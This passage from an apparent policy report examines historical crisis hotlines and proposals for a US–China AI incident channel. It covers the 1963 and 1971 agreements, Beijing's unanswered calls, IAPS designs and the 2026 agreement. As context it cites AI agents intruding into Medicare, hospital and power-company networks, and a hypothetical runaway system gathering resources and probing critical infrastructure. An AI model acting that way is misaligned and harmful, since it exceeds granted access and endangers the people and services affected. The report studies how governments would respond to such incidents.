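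The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the attack before Kosygin had heard of it elsewhere. The message reduced the risk that Moscow would misread the movements of American ships and aircraft in the area. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. A government whose AI system had malfunctioned abroad would want to send a similar message.

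Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the danger passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. A hotline can carry threats and lies as quickly as reassurance, and Miller gives other examples of its use to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, recalled helping to draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure".

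The governments at each end were also much slower than the machines. On 6 June 1967, Kosygin sent a message over the line about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently settled its contents. Johnson's reply reached Moscow five hours later. By then the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had been meeting for 43 minutes, and the American ambassador had to relay the reply himself.

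### The 1971 agreement and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The 1963 agreement left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency. In September 1971, the two governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which lists events that one side must report to the other:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, immediately, if it could create a risk of nuclear war
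- unidentified objects on a missile warning system, or signs of interference with the system, immediately, if they could create the same risk
- a planned missile launch that will leave national territory in the direction of the other country, in advance

The hotline was to be the main channel for urgent messages of this kind. Most proposals for AI reporting resemble the duty to report one's own accidents. A duty like the one about warning systems, which applies when a government has seen something alarming and doesn't know who caused it, would be useful for AI. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so a victim's government may well be the first to have something to report.

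A line that carries only emergencies is idle most of the time, so its staff get little practice. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange the routine notices required by arms control treaties. Under a 1988 agreement, whose text FAS publishes, each side notifies the other through the centres at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives only the planned date, launch area and impact area, which leaves little to mistranslate.

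The American centre operates around the clock. Its watch officers translate and transmit messages in six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. The department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) reports that the centre was exchanging information with more than 55 governments by 2012. By 2024, its work also covered chemical weapons destruction and international cyber incidents, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024).

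The American and Russian staff also test their line every two hours by contacting each other, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, so they should discover a broken circuit or an unstaffed desk within two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have proved their worth but admit that their contribution is hard to measure.

### The American lines to Beijing

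The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their militaries in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how Beijing has responded to American attempts to make contact in a crisis. The table is based on that review, with the 2009 case taken from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

| Year | Event | Response to the American attempt to talk |
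|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft mistakenly bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | A call rings unanswered, and officials talk about 24 hours later |
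| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | A Chinese general accepts reassurance from General Mark Milley |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

Not all of these were failures of a hotline. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, but in Freeman and McFarland's account of 2001, an ambassador telephoned the foreign ministry. That case is better evidence of Beijing's reluctance to talk than of anything about the line itself. In 2022, as Elmgren and Koh point out, China never formally suspended the defence link, but it cancelled the military talks around it, which made the link useless in practice.

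A call on the defence link also takes time to arrange. One government sends a request, and the two sides then set up an encrypted call or video conference. Elmgren and Koh say this requires 48 hours' notice. Fortune says the other side has 48 hours to respond, and that nothing in the agreement stops officials from talking immediately. On either reading, a government that doesn't want to talk can wait two days without breaking the agreement.

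The main success came in 2020, when Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence link to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Pentagon officials had learned, partly through unofficial contacts between the two countries, that China's military was seriously worried about a surprise attack. That fear gave Beijing a strong reason to take the call and find out what the Americans intended. In 2023 Beijing was angry about something that had already happened, and its defence ministry complained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

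### Why Beijing stays silent

Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders tend to see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". They think a hotline makes it safer for the United States to send ships and aircraft close to China, because the Americans can use it to explain away any collision. On this view, refusing the call keeps the risk high and so discourages the patrols.

Chinese officials have other reasons not to respond quickly on a crisis line. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick explanation might waste that chance. Officials also can't speak for their government until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days. A junior officer who talks to foreigners without permission risks being accused of acting under foreign influence.

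Ruhl argues that China's record of ignoring hotlines is a reason to work harder to build a shared habit of using them, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) applies the same argument to AI.

David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, had an experience that complicates the argument that routine traffic prepares a line for crises. He told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back and didn't. Their habit of answering the phone did not carry over to crises. Holiday greetings are poor practice for a crisis, though. A missile notice is better practice because it contains information that the other side needs and its staff have to act on. Routine traffic probably has to be of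 that kind to help.

The "speeders" objection also seems weaker for some AI incidents. For example, a warning that criminals have stolen a dangerous model doesn't excuse American conduct near China. The objection might still apply to a call about an American AI agent inside a Chinese network, because Beijing could take the call as an attempt to pass off espionage as an accident.

Freeman and McFarland advise Washington not to count on any of these lines in a crisis, but they suggest improvements. One, taken from Ruhl, is a text line that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without waiting for the leadership to agree on a position, and the sender would know whether to try another route.

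### Ruhl's proposal for AI

Ruhl argued for an AI hotline in June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risk. He proposed a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones, and wanted either option to cover both civilian and military systems.

In one scenario, an American military drone malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that the drone's actions are unintended.

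In the other, China learns that a leading civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI system that has begun to behave strangely. The system is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. China calls the United States, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

These scenarios need different people on the line. For the drone, an officer with authority over the swarm has to give a credible assurance. For the runaway system, engineers have to find out where it is running and how to stop it. The country that hosts the laboratory is best placed to do that, but it isn't connected to a line between Washington and Beijing.

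Ruhl also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement. It could require each side to notify the other of major training runs and of the deployment of new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement covers planned missile launches. Training runs would be harder to cover this way because they take place inside buildings and their existence may be a commercial or military secret. A missile launch is visible on radar and satellites, so a government gives little away by announcing it, and the other side will notice if it doesn't.

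He thought the idea was politically achievable, partly because experts on both sides had supported similar measures. Washington and Beijing did agree on an incident channel two years later. He also warned that both governments would have to use the line, not just set it up.

### What AI changes

Miller notes that a leaders' hotline bypasses the normal policy process and can temporarily cut most of the government out of the conversation. That saves time in a nuclear crisis, but in an AI incident it could exclude the only people who understand the message. A president roughly understands what it means when a missile test goes wrong, but few leaders could judge whether an AI agent that has obtained access tokens for a cloud service is a nuisance or an emergency.

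An AI hotline would need to carry technical data as well as text. The 1984 upgrade to the U.S.-Soviet hotline added fax machines so that leaders could send maps, charts and drawings, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). An AI hotline would similarly need to send files that the receiver's computers can read directly, such as lists of network addresses to block.

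A bigger change is that private companies own the AI systems. In 1967, Johnson could find out where his aircraft carriers were by asking the navy. If Beijing asked Washington whether an AI agent was American, the answer would be in a company's logs, and only that company might be able to switch the agent off. A government's duty officer would need an emergency number for every frontier developer, an engineer at each one who answers at night, and the legal power to demand an answer.

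AI also makes forgery easier. Software can imitate a leader's voice and face, so a familiar voice on the phone is now weaker proof of identity. Unprotected text is even easier to fake. A forged warning that a rival's model had escaped could lead a government to shut down its own networks or to retaliate.

Typed messages have an advantage here because computers can sign them. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The two sides could exchange public keys in person, much as the embassies once handled the tapes, so that nobody could substitute a false one. If a leader telephoned, the staff could hang up, call back on a number they already had, and ask for a code sent over the text line.

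A valid signature shows which key signed the message, but not whether the message is true or whether an intruder has taken over the sender's terminal. It would make sense to keep that terminal off the internet, lock the key inside separate hardware and require two officers to approve each message. Those precautions add a few minutes, a small part of the total delay.

### A time budget for one warning

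Suppose an AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital's computer systems, and an alarm has just gone off at the company that runs the agent. The middle column of the table gives assumed times for two governments that have prepared well. Both have duty officers awake, they share a form with fields already translated, and the company has a number to call.

The right-hand column replaces three of those assumptions with delays from existing rules and a past crisis: the 24 hours that California and New York allow developers in emergencies, the ten hours that the Soviet government took to send its message on 6 June 1967, and the 48 hours that the defence link allows for a response.

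| Step | Prepared governments | With delays from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confirms the alarm and identifies the country | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Developer reports to its national authority | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Duty officer checks the report and fills in the form | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Senior official approves the message | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| The line transmits it | 1 minute | 1 minute |
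| Receiver translates and acknowledges it | 15 minutes | 48 hours |
| Receiver identifies and calls the hospital | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Hospital disconnects the affected systems | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 46 minutes | 84 hours 46 minutes |

In the slow case, more than half of the three and a half days is spent waiting for the other government to respond, and a better-prepared sender could not shorten that wait. In the fast case, the slowest step is the developer's check that the alarm is real. Transmission takes one minute in both cases, so a faster connection would save almost no time.

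The slow case is pessimistic because it adds up three long delays that need not occur together. But both columns are also optimistic, because they leave out the time it takes to notice an incident and raise the alarm. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, about 15 times as long as the whole slow case.

If the developer telephoned the hospital directly, the warning could take effect in an hour and 45 minutes: 60 minutes to confirm the alarm, 15 for the call and 30 to disconnect. Warning a single known victim through a line between governments would take longer. The line is more valuable when the developer doesn't know who else is at risk, when hundreds of hospitals need the same warning, or when the other government might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

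Less than four hours would be quick enough for many incidents. Attackers take about ten hours to exploit a new flaw, for example, according to an Australian estimate. But it would be far too slow in Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system, where the governments have minutes. They could save half an hour by letting duty officers send certain warnings without approval, and up to an hour more by sending them before the developer has confirmed the alarm, though this would lead to more false alarms. Even with both changes, the process would take more than two hours.

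For events that fast, governments need to send the message beforehand. A government could give notice of a risky test, as it now does for a missile launch, stating the time, the kind of system and a number to call if something strange happens. The other side could then have staff ready and would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Companies would resist if the notice revealed what they were building, so it would have to be brief.

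### Leaders, technical agencies or many states

A line between leaders is best for messages that depend on the sender's authority. If a drone swarm is heading for a Chinese ship, Beijing will want to hear from someone who commands the US armed forces. It is less suitable for working out a solution. Simon and Simon found the hotline a poor channel for negotiation in 1967, when the real bargaining went on between ambassadors in New York. Another drawback was that the hotline's speed left less time for slower, informal contacts. On 10 June, a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would respond if Moscow intervened, but they met too late to affect events.

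Technical agencies could handle most AI incidents better. Their staff would understand the message, and they could exchange enough routine notices to stay in practice. Elmgren and Koh favour civilian agencies over military ones for their proposed channel, because military contacts are often among the first that governments cut off in a political quarrel. But staff at a technical agency in Beijing would face the same restrictions as other Chinese officials, so they might not reply while the leadership deliberated. The two governments would have to agree in advance that duty officers may acknowledge any message and answer a short list of factual questions, such as whether an AI agent is still running.

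A network linking many states would suit incidents that start in a third country. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. The draft treaty's hotline would also link many states. If each pair of states shared a separate secret key, the number of keys would grow quickly as members joined, but with digital signatures each state needs only one secret key and one public key.

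The American risk reduction centre's work with more than 55 governments suggests that exchanging messages with dozens of states is manageable, at least for routine notices. Secrecy is harder. Any member could exploit a reported software flaw, so senders would need to be able to choose who receives each message. A government could also choose not to answer, however resilient the network is.

It seems most sensible to connect technical agencies first, starting with the few countries that have frontier developers and using a message format that others can adopt later. The existing lines between leaders could take over when an incident threatens to become a military crisis. Duty officers would then need a written list of the cases in which they must wake a minister.

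## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China would be the natural countries to connect first, and in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Each government published one sentence about it.

### How the two governments got there

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and there was no second round. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no office to apply this principle and no procedure for raising a suspected violation.

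President Trump's administration returned to the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Elmgren and Koh, China's foreign ministry afterwards announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails", which might cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

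The eight weeks ended in mid-July. Reuters first reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), and the first session came later. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry announced the session in late September, after four days of trade talks in New York and Washington. The Americans had entered those talks with Bessent's proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng for notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and the White House announced the channel the next day.

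Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue as part of the existing trade consultations. Both are senior officials who already meet often and can get a decision from their leaders. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it too. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

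Observers in the two countries explain Washington's interest in opposite ways. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators claim the Trump administration wanted talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the advantage in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him room to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Chinese negotiators share the commentators' view, they may ask for something in return for cooperating.

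### The American and Chinese texts

The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues point out. Instead, each government published its own list of outcomes. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese list is the foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item.

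| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but used "AI" in its own text.

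Researchers usually use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. By that definition, there has never been an SI incident, and none of the 2026 break-ins would belong in the channel. The US government plainly uses the term as another word for AI, so the difference should cause no trouble if the two sides put that meaning in writing. If they don't, an official who wants to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could use the channel's name as an excuse.

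Both texts call the November exchange the "next" one, which fits the Chinese commerce ministry's claim that a first session had already taken place. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, describes the November talks as the first.

The Chinese list also says the two armed forces are to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Their working group held its first meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. Neither government has explained whether the AI channel covers military systems, so it is unclear whether a notice about a malfunctioning drone would belong on that channel, a military line or both.

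### What neither text defines

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the control network of a Chinese power company at 3 a.m. in Beijing, which is early afternoon in Washington. The American company notices within the hour, while the power is still on.

The developer has no clear duty to tell the federal government, and neither text gives private companies a role in the channel. If the developer calls an official anyway, the official has to decide whether what happened is an "AI incident". The term is undefined, so the answer could depend on whether an intrusion counts before it does any damage.

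The official then has to find the American end of the channel. Bessent leads the dialogue, but neither text names an agency to operate the line. The line would need staff at night because office hours in Washington and Beijing never overlap, so a message sent during one capital's working day would otherwise sit unread until the other's next morning.

Even after the message arrives, Beijing has no deadline for acknowledging it or replying. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers may have found the intruder themselves and concluded that it was an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, calls a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction" but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

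These gaps are normal for a summit announcement. Diplomats had about six months to settle such details in the 1963 hotline agreement. The AI channel will need a similar document, but nobody has published one.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. If the two sides attached numbers or examples to "serious" and "promptly", those words would begin to define a threshold and a deadline.

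Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would take the dialogue beyond incidents and closer to the "insights about dangerous capabilities" in the draft treaty. Methods are easier to exchange than results, though, because an American laboratory could explain how it tests a model for hacking ability without revealing how well its newest model did.

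Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Nobody announced what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

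Bessent also said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but looser, because "involvement" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only that someone approves the operation at the start.

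Neither the promise of guardrails nor the military principle settled how the incident channel would work. As of 21 November, it was unclear whether officials had held the dialogue's November session as a separate meeting, or whether either government could yet send a notice through the channel. The Korea Times took the White House fact sheet's promise of another exchange by November to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. If that is right, the exchange took place but produced no published procedure.

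Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their talks are expected to focus on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, according to AsiaOne. The leaders could still make progress on the channel by naming the agency at each end and setting a deadline for the two agencies to exchange test messages. They could do this before settling the harder question of what counts as an incident.

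The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite a new dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. This is mildly encouraging, but Beijing had known for months that the summit was coming and wanted it to succeed, whereas a crisis call leaves no time to prepare and often comes when one side is angry.

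### A voluntary channel between civilian agencies

IAPS, the think tank where Elmgren and Koh work, has proposed two designs that would fill many of the gaps. The first, from July 2026, is a channel for urgent AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing are too slow for some AI incidents and too exposed to political quarrels, and that they lack technical staff and shared procedures for AI.

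The proposed channel would be voluntary and would connect only the United States and China, because those countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. Its messages would be called "notifications" rather than "reports" to avoid suggesting a regulatory duty. They would carry technical facts about dangers both governments have reason to fear, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Other channels would handle clearly hostile acts attributed to a state.

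This last rule could be hard to apply, because the victim often doesn't know at first who is responsible. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. In the first hour, the Chinese power company might not be able to tell which it was facing. The channel should accept messages about incidents of unknown origin and exclude only the later argument over blame.

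Three tiers would govern when each side uses the channel and how it operates. Elmgren and Koh base the design on the Frontier Model Forum's separation of information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, so the tiers would presumably range from routine exchanges, which would keep the staff in practice, to notices of particular incidents, to live contact during an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, while CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. The two could run an AI Risk Reduction Center together, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The nuclear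 centre similarly has a diplomat in charge and a senior military officer as deputy.

On the Chinese side, either the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead. The foreign ministry is the State Department's usual counterpart but lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI and has close ties to the senior leadership. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state agency, but Elmgren and Koh want it to take part only as a state agency.

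So far, the governments have had Bessent and He lead the dialogue rather than the agencies that IAPS recommends. Both are negotiators with large portfolios, and neither the Treasury nor a vice premier's office is an obvious place for a technical watch desk. They could still settle the terms and then hand the channel to the recommended agencies. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the American staff who talk to Beijing about AI accidents would work in the same department as the officials who restrict China's access to chips.

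Elmgren and Koh expect many Americans to object that Beijing might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried about AI, because then neither would be doing the other a favour. They see signs of this. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards more oversight of frontier models. Xi has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and has recently stressed "technological loss of control".

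### A standing dialogue modelled on maritime talks

The second IAPS design, from September 2026, is a U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Under Godek and Elmgren's proposal, officials would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic rules, establish procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Most hotline proposals don't include these reviews. If Beijing found an American notice late or unclear, both sides could use a review to fix the procedure before the next emergency.

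Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Its subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and civilian matters. The governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI problems in the physical world, such as a malfunctioning drone.

This is broader than the July channel, which would stay in civilian agencies. The two designs fit together reasonably well, because governments could use the dialogue to write the rules and the channel to send messages. Including industry is sensible, since developers would know whether they could supply the facts for a proposed form within an hour. But companies might hesitate to discuss security failures in front of Chinese officials, so the governments would have to limit what industry representatives share.

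Godek and Elmgren take as their main model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

The maritime agreement's record supports them only in part. The agreement did not prevent the spy-plane collision of 2001. China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. But the dialogue survived, and officers from both countries held the 2026 annual session in Shanghai, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A 20-month gap would do more damage in AI, because developers may release several generations of models in that time and the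 definitions would need constant revision.

### How much analysts expect

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to pass laws requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

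Elmgren and Koh would start the channel before those domestic systems are ready. They accept that a government that knows little about what its own companies are doing could cause confusion, but worry that waiting for mature reporting laws would take too long. They seem right about the timing, provided the duty officers are careful. If Beijing asked whether an AI agent was American, an official in Washington might answer "no" in good faith because the developer had not reported anything. Until reporting laws exist, officials on both sides often won't know the answer yet, and they should be allowed to say so.

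Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. One leaked notice about an unpatched flaw might stop both governments from sending details.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more sceptical of the wider diplomacy. He thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build some confidence. The Straits Times reports that Chan likewise considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

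Others set a lower standard. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal was to begin talking about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The dialogue had partly met that standard by September, since the commerce ministry reported an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but such an exchange would not help a duty officer who needed to send a warning.

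Weak bureaucratic capacity may explain why the official texts contain so little detail. Two leaders can agree on a channel quickly, but somebody then has to draft definitions, recruit translators and engineers, and get intelligence agencies and companies to accept the procedures. If neither government assigns people to this work, the channel will have no process for using it. The delay between the May and September summits and the choice of two trade negotiators to lead the talks both fit this explanation. KJZZ also reports that Trump's November trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking, and that technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

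A lack of capacity is probably not the whole explanation. With the State Department's nuclear centre and the Cyberspace Administration's incident reporting, both countries already have the people and equipment for at least a basic channel. Neither has publicly assigned responsibility for it, a problem that is easier to fix than a shortage of skills.

### Comparison with the draft treaty

The table compares the agreed channel and the July IAPS proposal with Article VIII of Miotti and Wasil's draft.

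| | Channel agreed in September | IAPS's proposed channel | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sending a message compulsory? | No duty stated | No | Yes |
| Which states take part? | Two | Two at first, perhaps more later | Every State Party |
| Does it cover incidents? | Yes, but undefined | Yes, if they need an urgent, large-scale response | Only if they fit a broader category |
| Does it cover dangerous capabilities? | Not mentioned | Not without an incident | Yes |
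| What must developers do? | Nothing | Nothing new; CAISI would use its existing contacts | Share the same information as states |
| What about suspected breaches? | No rules to breach | Left to other forums | States and developers must report them |
| Who operates it? | Not stated | Civilian agencies | Not stated; leaders use it |

The draft treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, so the United States and China could in principle be its first parties. The ban is a bigger obstacle than the number of members, because neither government has shown any interest in outlawing its own developers' frontier models.

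The channel also omits capabilities, which is a more serious gap. If a Chinese laboratory got a test result like the one in the water-plant case, Beijing could say nothing without violating the September agreement. The dialogue could cover such findings if Bessent's planned exchange on testing expands to include results.

Governments can start a voluntary channel now. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a treaty, whereas the September agreement needed no Senate vote. With a voluntary channel, an American official could also tell Beijing that a company's AI agent had got into a Chinese network without admitting that the United States had violated a treaty. Elmgren and Koh count such a channel among the available tools that require the least from either government, and it would give the two sides real cases to use in writing better definitions.

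The argument for a binding duty to report is that governments are least likely to volunteer the incidents that embarrass them most. A duty could also help officials who want to report. If China's leadership had agreed in advance that certain events must be reported, a duty officer in Beijing would not have to wait for approval of each message. A duty between governments would also give each of them a reason to pass the domestic reporting laws that Triolo considers necessary.

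After opening their hotline in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to agree on events that each side had to report. AI developers may move too quickly for governments to wait that long. In the meantime, the United States and China could each require their own developers to report to them, while messages between the two governments remain voluntary.

The first binding rule between the United States and China could be as small as a promise to acknowledge any message within an hour. The sender would know at once if the other side broke it.

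## Why states report or stay silent

A government knows at once if nobody acknowledges its message, but it may never learn that another government withheld a report. Despite this problem, states have accepted duties to report on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and biological research. Their record on those duties is the best evidence of how they would treat a similar duty for AI.

### Nuclear accidents

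A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty that would have required a warning. The treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect on 27 October 1986. The IAEA is the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and inspects nuclear sites.

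The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give warning of an accident when two conditions are met. The accident must have released radioactive material from a reactor or another listed facility, or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state. A government therefore has to give warning before anyone abroad is harmed, but it is the first to judge whether its own accident is serious enough.

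If both conditions hold, the state has to notify the countries that may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith". This first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about:

- the facility involved
- the cause, and how the accident may develop
- the radioactive release and how it will probably behave over time
- the weather, which determines where the release will travel
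- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site

The reporting state must update its information as the emergency develops and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states promptly. Each party also names a contact point that is available at all hours. Article VIII of the draft AI treaty has none of these details, though most would be easy to copy.

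The Convention still leaves gaps. It requires states to report accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. Its list of facilities includes any reactor "wherever located" but not nuclear weapons, so a state may choose whether to report an accident with a warhead. The draft AI treaty has a similar gap for military laboratories.

States' compliance with this duty is hard to judge because few accidents since 1986 have been serious enough to trigger it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was responsible, and no state has admitted to the release. The vague threshold for notification makes such silence easier to justify. The levels that reached most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so the state responsible could have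 argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more precise trigger. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) bind 196 countries and took effect in June 2007. Some diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require a report. For other events, according to the WHO's *Reporting events*, a government has 48 hours to answer four questions:

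1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

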